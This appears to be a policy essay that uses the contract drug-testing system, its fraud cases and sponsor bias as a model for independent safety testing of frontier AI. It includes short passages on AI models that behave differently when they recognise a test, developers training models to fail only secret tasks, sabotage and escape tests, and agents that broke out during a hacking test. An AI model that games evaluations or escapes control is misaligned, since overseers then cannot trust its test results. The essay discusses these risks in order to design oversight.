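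This works much like the chain of accreditation behind a bicycle helmet, except that governments inspect the laboratories. All 38 OECD members and seven other countries take part, and the OECD estimates that the system saves around €410 million a year. Japan must accept the study as evidence, but it can still conclude from it that the pill is too dangerous. The system covers only non-clinical safety tests. For human trials, the ICH guideline is meant to help regulators accept one another's data, but it doesn't oblige them to.

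### Industrial Bio-Test

In the early 1970s, Industrial Bio-Test Laboratories (IBT), near Chicago, was the largest private testing laboratory in the United States. It carried out about 22,000 toxicology studies for drug, chemical and other companies, and did over a third of all tests in private laboratories.

Many of the studies were worthless. A former assistant testified that wild rats got into the animal rooms and chewed the feet of the caged rats. Staff replaced dead animals with live ones without recording it. The assistant also testified that he watched a manager, Paul Wright, make up body weights for periods when nobody had weighed the animals. In 1976 Adrian Gross, an FDA scientist reviewing IBT's raw data, repeatedly found the abbreviation "TBD/TDA", which marked animals whose bodies were "too badly decomposed" to examine.

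In 1975 a manager at Monsanto, a chemical company and IBT's largest customer, read a draft IBT report that described one of Monsanto's industrial chemicals as "slightly tumorigenic". The manager asked IBT to write "does not appear to be carcinogenic" instead, and IBT made the change. Wright had worked for Monsanto before he joined IBT, and he returned there afterwards. In 1983 a federal court convicted him and two of his former IBT colleagues of fraud. The EPA, the American environmental regulator, had registered some pesticides using IBT's data, and many of them needed lengthy retesting.

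By then the FDA had responded with GLP, which came into force in June 1979. FDA's *Part I*, a background document for its inspection programme, explains that FDA inspections in the 1970s had found studies that fell short of acceptable practice. Some came from the drug company G.D. Searle, which had run part of the work itself, so hiring outsiders wasn't the only cause of the problems.

GLP would have made IBT's fraud much harder to hide. Each weight Wright invented would have needed a dated entry by the person who supposedly took it, and the quality-assurance unit would have had to check those entries against the report. The rules work less well against a customer like Monsanto, because a sponsor can still read a draft and ask for a gentler conclusion. The study director would still have to sign the report, though, and an inspector could compare it with the data.

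### Four hundred medicines and one CRO

Most of the recent scandals involve generic drugs. A company that copies an existing pill doesn't have to repeat the large trials. It only has to show that its version is bioequivalent, meaning it delivers the same amount of the drug into the body at about the same rate. A CRO usually gives both versions to a few dozen healthy volunteers and measures the drug in their blood. As a rule, the 90% confidence interval for the ratio between the two versions' measurements must lie between 80% and 125%.

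Synapse Labs, a CRO in the Indian city of Pune, did many of these studies for companies selling in Europe. After Spain's medicines agency found that Synapse was breaching good clinical practice, the EMA reviewed the medicines Synapse had tested. EMA's *Synapse Labs Pvt. Ltd* (2023) describes data irregularities and inadequate documentation and computer systems. The review covered more than 400 medicines, some already on sale and others awaiting approval. The EMA recommended suspending or refusing authorisation for all but about 35, which had enough supporting data from other sources.

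Some of the companies asked the EMA to re-examine its decision, which spared one more medicine from suspension, according to EMA's *Synapse Labs Pvt. Ltd* (2024). The decision became binding across the EU in May 2024, although countries could keep critical medicines available for up to two years. The EMA suspended the medicines because the evidence that they worked like the originals could not be trusted. It had no evidence that any of them were harmful or ineffective.

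In *Synchron Research Service*, EMA also recommended suspending around 100 medicines because of irregularities at Synchron, another Indian CRO, while around 20 had adequate data from elsewhere. In the United States, between 100 and 200 generic drug applications lost their equivalence rating because of studies by Synchron and a second CRO, according to Citeline's *More Than 100 Applications Lost Equivalence Rating Thanks To Allegedly Falsified Data*. Pharmacists can't automatically substitute a generic for the branded drug without that rating, so the generic's maker stands to lose most of its sales.

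Slides by an FDA official, *Data Integrity and Data Quality Issues in Abbreviated New Drug Applications* (Ren, 2026), show how such cases can come to light. They describe a study with two groups of volunteers. In the first group, the generic's peak level in the blood was nearly three times that of the original. In the second, which took the drugs at the same site a week apart from the first, it was about a third of the original's. The FDA suspected that someone had swapped samples. Inspectors then found a laboratory notebook listing pairs of volunteers whose blood levels had risen and fallen almost identically. The FDA also compared the CRO's work with studies of the same drugs elsewhere, and found that some drugs had failed at another CRO with more volunteers but passed at this one with fewer.

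Ren lists six CROs about which the FDA has issued data-integrity notices since 2011, one in Houston and five in India. So short a list could mean that serious fraud is rare or that the FDA rarely catches it. All of Ren's case studies concern bioequivalence, where a regulator can compare the results with those for the original drug and often several rival copies. Fraud in the first trials of a completely new drug would be harder to spot this way, because there is nothing comparable to check the results against. The cases are therefore weak evidence of how honest CROs are when they run large trials.

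They do show that the penalties reach the sponsor, which gives every generic company a reason to inspect its CRO before hiring it. They also show how much damage can spread when hundreds of products rely on one tester, and how long regulators can take to act. FDA inspectors visited Raptim Research, the latest CRO on Ren's list, in April 2023, but the FDA did not tell the public until March 2025 that the company had submitted false information, according to Faegre Drinker's *FDA Identifies Data Quality and Study Conduct Concerns With Raptim Research*. Raptim had recorded skin samples from one donor as if they came from another. The FDA rejected all of Raptim's laboratory studies of this type, but decided to consider its studies on volunteers case by case because it had found unreliable methods in them but no falsified data.

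India has since tightened its own supervision. Citeline's *Another One Bites The Dust* reports that contract research organisations (CROs) there had to register with the authorities from spring 2025.

### Honest data, favourable results

A trial can favour the sponsor without anyone falsifying anything. Cochrane, which summarises medical evidence, combined the findings of 75 papers in its 2017 review *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*. The papers compared company-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies.

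| Outcome | Risk ratio, industry against other sponsors | 95% confidence interval | Quality of the evidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Favourable results on whether the product works | 1.27 | 1.17 to 1.37 | Moderate |
| Favourable overall conclusions | 1.34 | 1.19 to 1.51 | Low |
| Favourable results on harms | 1.37 | 0.64 to 2.93 | Very low |

A ratio of 1.27 means that if 50 out of 100 independent studies found that a product worked, about 64 out of 100 company-sponsored studies would. The estimate for harms is too imprecise to be useful. Company-sponsored studies were also less likely than independent ones to reach conclusions that matched their own results.

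Poor procedure doesn't explain the gap. Company-sponsored studies did as well as the others on the usual checks, such as how researchers assigned patients to treatments, and they were better at keeping people unaware of who got which treatment. The reviewers concluded that standard checks miss a bias. Medical Xpress' *Industry funding biases drug trial studies in favor of sponsors' products* (2017) lists ways sponsors may influence a study, including the question it asks, its design, the analysis, and which results get published. For instance, the migraine company could compare its pill with a weak dose of a rival drug. Even if a CRO ran the trial flawlessly and every record passed inspection, the pill would look better than it is.

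Bias may not explain the whole gap. Companies have good reason to drop weak drugs early, so the ones they pay to test in large trials may be more likely to work. The review compared different studies by different sponsors, so it can't fully separate this effect from bias.

A later study, *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022*, found that results favoured the sponsor in 92% of trials funded only by industry and 80% of those with mixed funding. Who analysed the data mattered less. Results were favourable in 93% of trials with only industry analysts and 87% of the others, a difference that could be due to chance. Journals and doctors pay more attention to successes, so the most cited trials probably exaggerate how often sponsors get favourable results.

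Neither study shows whether CROs reduce or increase the bias, because both grouped trials by who paid for them. A company-funded trial might have been run by the company's own staff, a university or a CRO. Finding out would require comparing trials that companies ran themselves with similar ones that they outsourced to CROs.

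## Could AI testing be organised on the model of contract clinical research?

Much of AI testing could be organised like contract clinical research, but the drug system works largely because a regulator reads the results, and the United States has no close equivalent for AI. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safe before sale* (2023) examined what the oversight of foundation models (general-purpose models on which other products run) could learn from the FDA. Most proposals to apply lessons from the drug industry to AI concern the regulator. *Comparing AI Labs and Pharmaceutical Companies*, written by a physician, complains that people rarely discuss lessons from the drug companies themselves, such as how they spread testing over many organisations that each answer for their own work.

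### Who would play which part

The essay describes a plausible AI counterpart for nearly every role in drug development, but notes that most of these counterparts don't exist yet. It compares METR, for example, to the laboratories that test drugs on animals. The table lists the main roles as of December 2026.

| Drug development | Counterpart in AI | Status | What is missing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
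| Sponsor | The developer | Exists | A duty in American law to have outsiders test the model |
| CRO | A coordinator that hires laboratories and assembles their results | Missing | Anyone who does this job |
| Specialist laboratory | SecureBio, Irregular, Apollo, METR and others | Exists in part | Accreditation, common rules on records, and enough laboratories |
| Protocol | A written test plan | Exists in part | A copy that somebody outside the contract holds |
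| Raw data | Transcripts of every attempt, with settings and scores | Exists in part | A duty to keep them and show them to an inspector |
| Ethics board | A body that asks whether the test itself is dangerous | Missing | Anyone with the power to stop a test |
| Inspector | Somebody who compares the report with the raw data | Missing | A right of entry, and penalties |
| Regulator | The EU's AI Office; in the United States, CAISI tests models but can't block them | Exists in part | Approval before release |

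AI developers could manage without a coordinator, as large drug companies often do when they run their own trials. But a coordinator would help because evaluators are small and specialised, and it would also stop developers from writing the summaries of their own tests. The lack of an inspector is a more serious problem. Brundage and colleagues want a non-profit "auditor of auditors", modelled on the American board that inspects accountants. The non-profit could revoke an evaluator's accreditation, and the government would approve its standards.

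### One model, from test plan to release

Suppose a developer wants to release a new model in eight weeks, and the model might help people attack computer networks or make a virus. The numbers below are invented.

In the first week, the developer files a test plan with a public body. Like a trial protocol, the plan specifies what the laboratories will measure, how many attempts they will make, how they will analyse the results and when they would stop early. It also commits the developer to a response to the results. For example, a laboratory that tests hacking will give the model 40 attempts to take over a simulated company network, and if more than 10% succeed, the developer will offer the model only to vetted security firms. Because the public body has a dated copy of the plan, it can expose a developer that runs five tests and reports only the best one.

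The developer then hires a coordinator, which contracts with two accredited laboratories, one for hacking and one for biology. A developer that expected bad results might try to swap a strict laboratory for a lenient one. Brundage and colleagues suggest standard terms of engagement to prevent this. The public body could also demand a reason for any change of laboratory and ask the dropped laboratory for its account.

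Testing takes up weeks three to five. The laboratories keep their tasks secret, because a developer that knew them could train the model to fail only those tasks. NIST, the American standards institute that houses CAISI, already runs a similar voluntary programme, which tests models in a closed environment on data their developers haven't seen. Its first tasks involve analysing images, so it shows only that the arrangement is practical. The biology laboratory has no time for an eight-week trial with beginners, so it uses written tests and expert testers instead. It compares the scores with those of models that went through an earlier trial and finds nothing alarming.

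The hacking laboratory runs the test, and the model takes over the network in 9 of 40 attempts, or 22.5%. With so few attempts, the true rate could be from about 11% to 38%, but even 11% is over the limit. The laboratory sends the transcripts to the public body at the same time as it tells the developer the score. An animal laboratory keeps its raw data in an archive for inspectors to visit, since much of the data is tissue and paper. Transcripts cost almost nothing to copy, so a public body can hold them from the start, in case someone later loses the originals, deliberately or not.

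The developer objects that three of the nine takeovers exploited a mistake in the simulation. It could well be right, because simulated networks have bugs. Without those three, the rate is 15%, with a range of about 6% to 30%. That rate is still over the limit, but the excess could now be due to chance. The laboratory's quality-assurance staff can insist that the report give both figures, and an inspector can read the three transcripts to see whether the mistake was real.

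The coordinator assembles everything in week six. A bad result can easily get lost in a summary, for instance if the coordinator writes that the model "showed moderate ability in simulated settings". So each laboratory should send its own signed report to the public body and be free to say publicly that the summary misrepresents its findings. Brundage and colleagues propose giving the unredacted report to the company's board and executives, and in some cases to regulators, and a redacted version to the public.

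In the United States, the developer normally then decides whether to release the model, and it could ignore its own plan and sell the model to everyone. By this stage it would be hard for anyone to hide the result, but the American rules described earlier wouldn't make the developer act on it. The public body would need the power to delay a release that breaks the filed plan, or at least to make the developer publish its reasons.

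Another gap is that a developer could privately run similar tests before it files anything, and retrain the model until it passes. That is welcome if the model has become safer. If it has only learned to do badly on one kind of simulated network, the secret tasks might reveal this, but only if they differ enough from the ones the developer practised on.

### Who should choose the testers?

In the example, the developer chooses its coordinator and, through it, the laboratories. A public body could assign them instead, or the government could do the testing itself.

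| Design | Nearest precedent | How a bad result could still disappear | What the design needs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Developer chooses among inspected evaluators | CROs, FedRAMP's assessors | The evaluator softens it to keep the client | Inspectors who read raw data and can end an evaluator's business |
| Public body assigns evaluators | The reformed system in Gujarat | The developer withholds access, or the public body picks a pliable evaluator | Several evaluators able to do each job, and a legal right of access |
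| Government tests directly | CAISI, the AI Security Institute | Officials keep it secret | Many specialists, and freedom to publish |

*Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) compares who does the auditing in nine existing systems, including those for aircraft, medical software, company accounts and the cybersecurity of nuclear plants. It divides each audit into three jobs, which are developing the test, collecting the evidence and judging it. Public bodies did more of this work where failures could badly hurt outsiders, the risks were poorly understood, checking was expensive and the information was sensitive. In aviation, public bodies are heavily involved in all three jobs. For the security of radio devices, private auditors collect and judge the evidence, and the government assesses only the auditors.

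By this logic, who should test an AI model depends on the test. Stein and colleagues would have public bodies take a direct part in test attacks on a model when the attacks require access to its internals or bear on national security, perhaps alongside experts those bodies appoint. Private auditors under public supervision could review the developer's governance and most of its security, and run standard tests through the model's ordinary interface. In the example, a public body would run the virus and hacking tests on the version without safeguards, or appoint someone to do so. A private firm could check whether the developer followed its release procedure.

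As the paper acknowledges, its method shows who audits in those nine industries but not whether the audits work. Countries often end up with a system for historical reasons, and a bad one can last for decades. The Gujarat trial is better evidence for assigning evaluators because it measured auditors' honesty directly.

The paper also estimates how many people a public body would need by scaling audit staffing in other sectors to the American AI industry, whose revenue it put at $25 billion in 2024. The estimate is 100 to 200 people based on medical devices, 600 to 900 based on aviation, and 1,250 to 2,000 based on nuclear cybersecurity. This range is too wide to guide a budget, and the industry has grown since. Still, the estimates suggest that a few dozen people would not be enough, particularly since a single threat could occupy up to a dozen auditors, according to the paper.

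#### What happens when the government does the testing

CAISI had completed more than 40 assessments by May 2026, including some of unreleased models, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. It doesn't depend on developers' fees, but it answers to political superiors. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that the White House removed CAISI's new head after four days in April, and that the administration stopped it from publishing its assessments in June. The British institute has almost six times CAISI's funding and more than three times its staff. Anthropic's and OpenAI's published accounts of recent models list several weaknesses found by the British institute and none found by CAISI. CAISI could have reported faults privately, which may partly explain the difference.

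The newer federal testing programme is even more secretive. President Trump's order of 2 June, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), calls for a classified test of models' hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough to be covered. Developers can then voluntarily give the government access to those models for up to 30 days before releasing them to trusted partners.

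The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director both sets the threshold and decides which models have reached it, with no outsider to catch mistakes. It proposes using federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, as assessors. The centres' contracts restrict outside work, so they don't need developers' money, and they already have secure buildings. Government agencies would still make the final decision.

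This is close to the second design, and it seems a sensible improvement. But these centres depend on government sponsors, and the proposal would have the Defense Department appoint them. In March the department declared Anthropic a supply chain risk after the company refused to loosen its limits on autonomous weapons. Anthropic might reasonably doubt that department-appointed assessors would be neutral.

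Under an earlier agreement, Scale AI and CAISI, then called the US AI Safety Institute, would write tests together and Scale would run them. Developers could choose whether to share the results with the government. This arrangement saves the government from building its own testing facilities, but it lets a developer withhold a bad score.

For the most dangerous tests, it would probably be best if a public body assigned the evaluators and government testers repeated a sample of the work. There are so few evaluators that a developer might get the same one it would have picked, but that evaluator would no longer need the developer's approval to get its next job. Developers could still choose their own auditors for routine procedural checks, as long as somebody inspects those auditors.

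### No regulator that must say yes

CROs keep good records partly because the FDA can refuse to consider a study, and a sponsor without acceptable studies cannot sell the product. The June order creates no such pressure. It states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises a compulsory licence or clearance for new models.

Ten days later, the Commerce Department nonetheless ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, after Amazon researchers found a way round Fable's safeguards. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. Republic World's *US Lifts Export Restrictions on Anthropic's Most Advanced AI Models* reports that the department lifted the restrictions within three weeks, once Anthropic had added safeguards, but reserved the right to reimpose them.

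Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called this a licensing regime with no formal tests and no agreed threshold for what is too dangerous. CAISI seems to have tested the model days before the order, with little influence on the outcome. The legal basis is also uncertain. Reddie (2026) points out in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* that export controls govern transfers across borders, but the models' weights stay in the United States and customers abroad use the models over the internet.

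The episode weakens the objection that drug-style testing would give the government a new power to block releases, because the government has already blocked one. A developer with a filed plan and an agreed limit would at least know in advance what result might make it lose the right to sell.

Some critics oppose any approval power. *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* argues that models produce speech, so requiring developers to get approval first looks like advance censorship, which the US constitution mostly forbids. It argues for voluntary testing and shared standards instead. Hatheway (2026), in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, replies in effect that a review without consequences isn't meaningful oversight.

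Much of the drug-testing system could work for AI even if no regulator had the power to approve models. A government department could refuse to buy a model unless the developer had filed a test plan and kept the raw records, and an insurer could ask for the same. Brundage and colleagues recommend putting audit requirements into government purchasing. Even *Certified Safe* (2024), which argues for approval of frontier models, recommends that governments take several preparatory steps before requiring it.

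### What would the test have to show?

A migraine trial can count days with migraine, but AI testing has few measures that everyone accepts. AI Now Institute's *What can we learn from the FDA model for AI regulation* expresses doubt that this will change for general-purpose models, because nobody can list all their possible harms beforehand. It suggests that FDA-style checks are better suited to finished applications, such as a tool that reads X-rays. Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security* likewise reports little expectation that anyone can certify a model as safe.

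But the FDA approves a pill only for a stated use in stated patients. The plan in the example also makes a limited claim, about one model and one kind of network. The physician would go further and have developers narrow what their models can do until somebody can test them properly. Developers are unlikely to agree, since the range of things their models can do is a large part of what they sell.

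A drug sponsor agrees on a trial's measures with the FDA. Business Standard's *US AI accord* reports that, under the White House accord, AI developers will meet regularly to work out standards, so they could end up setting the tests for their own models.

A bigger difference is that drug trials look for accidental harm, while AI testing must also account for people who may spend months trying to misuse a model. The physician's essay calculates what a trial of misuse would require. For a developer to say with 95% confidence that fewer than 1 in 1,000 teams with a million dollars each could get dangerous help from its model, about 3,000 such teams would have to try and all would have to fail. If the true rate were exactly 1 in 1,000, the chance of 3,000 failures in a row would be 0.999^3000, or about 5%.

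At a million dollars per team, that trial would cost $3 billion. It would also rely on the assumption that the hired teams resemble real attackers and work separately, although real attackers share tricks. Laboratories will therefore mostly have to look for one attack that works. Such an attack shows that the danger is real, but if they find none, much more doubt remains than after a large drug trial.

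### Products that change, or notice the test

A manufacturer that alters a drug needs new evidence that the old results still apply, and AI developers could follow the same rule. But a model can also become more capable without any change by its developer, which has no close parallel in medicine. Somebody might publish better software for running it as an agent, or a new way round its safeguards. The AI Security Institute therefore lists outside developments among its reasons to test again. The public body would have to watch for such releases and order a retest, since a developer has little reason to volunteer for one.

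A model may also behave better because it recognises that it is being tested, and the drug system offers no remedy for this. Trials keep patients and doctors from knowing who got the real drug because their expectations can distort the results, but they don't have to deal with a drug that can recognise a test. AI laboratories can make tests look more like ordinary work, examine the model's internals, and compare test behaviour with records from real use. None of these methods is reliable enough yet to support a pass mark. A plan like the one in the example should therefore treat good behaviour in a test as weaker evidence than a demonstrated ability.

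### Weeks instead of years

Human trials of a drug take six or seven years, while a frontier model can be out of date within months. But many AI tests are quick, and the AI Security Institute sorts its tests into three tiers. Automated tests take a few days, or one to two weeks with checking and reporting. Tests with some manual work take another week or two, and the most thorough tests, which use full teams of experts, take several weeks. A worrying result in one tier triggers the next, so a weak model wouldn't have to wait for all three.

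Developers could save more time by keeping laboratories under standing contracts and letting them start testing partly trained models. Trials with human volunteers could run on a separate schedule. These changes would leave a delay of a few weeks for the most capable models, close to the 30 days already requested under the federal programme.

Low spending is also part of the problem. The physician estimates that safety and quality work takes 50% to 90% of drug companies' research and development budgets, and a low single-digit percentage of AI developers' budgets. The comparison is somewhat unfair because the drug figure includes the cost of candidates that didn't work. But even if the gap were much smaller, developers could pay for more testing. They probably worry less about the expense than about losing time to a rival. A rule that delayed all of them equally would ease that worry, at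 least among companies in the same country.

### Sharing secrets with testers

Contract research organisations work for competing drug companies, much as METR works with both Anthropic and OpenAI. Drug companies can tolerate this partly because they usually patent a new compound before they test it in people, so a leak doesn't let a rival sell it. AI developers protect many of their training methods only by keeping them secret.

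Most of the tests in the example require access to the model but not to the details of how it was trained, and testing laboratories can run them on the developer's computers. The case for a public body is stronger when an evaluator needs access to the model's internals, because the body's staff can hold security clearances. Outside evaluators already face significant limits on access, and rising security requirements will probably tighten them, according to Coefficient Giving's *Capability evaluations are not on track*.

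The public body's archive would be a security risk because it would contain every developer's most dangerous results, including what models told testers about making viruses. Drug regulators hold many trade secrets, but few of their files would be as useful to a terrorist. It might be safer for each developer to keep the most dangerous transcripts on a locked system while the public body holds a digital fingerprint of each file, which would reveal any later change.

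### Danger before release

Unlike an untested drug in storage, an AI model can do damage inside the company that built it, long before anyone proposes to sell it. A test plan that the developer files eight weeks before release may therefore come too late.

The FDA first reviews a drug years before it goes on sale, when the sponsor asks to give it to a person for the first time. A similar rule could require a developer to file a short plan before it lets a new model work as an agent on the company's own systems. The first tests would cover sabotage and escape, and tests of what customers might do with the model could come later.

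Two recent proposals also cover more than a model's release. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) would put independent examiners inside developers while they make key decisions, as the Pentagon does at weapons factories. It would also have the government sort models into hazard levels covering loss of control as well as weapons and cyberattacks. In *Trust but Verify*, a study of how California should carry out SB 53, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) warn that the state will have to deal with AI that fully automates AI research, much of which would happen before any product reached the public.

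Testing an AI model can itself be dangerous. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were taking a hacking test. A drug trial can't start without an ethics board's approval, but nobody outside OpenAI had to approve this test. An outside reviewer might have asked how OpenAI knew the agents couldn't get out.
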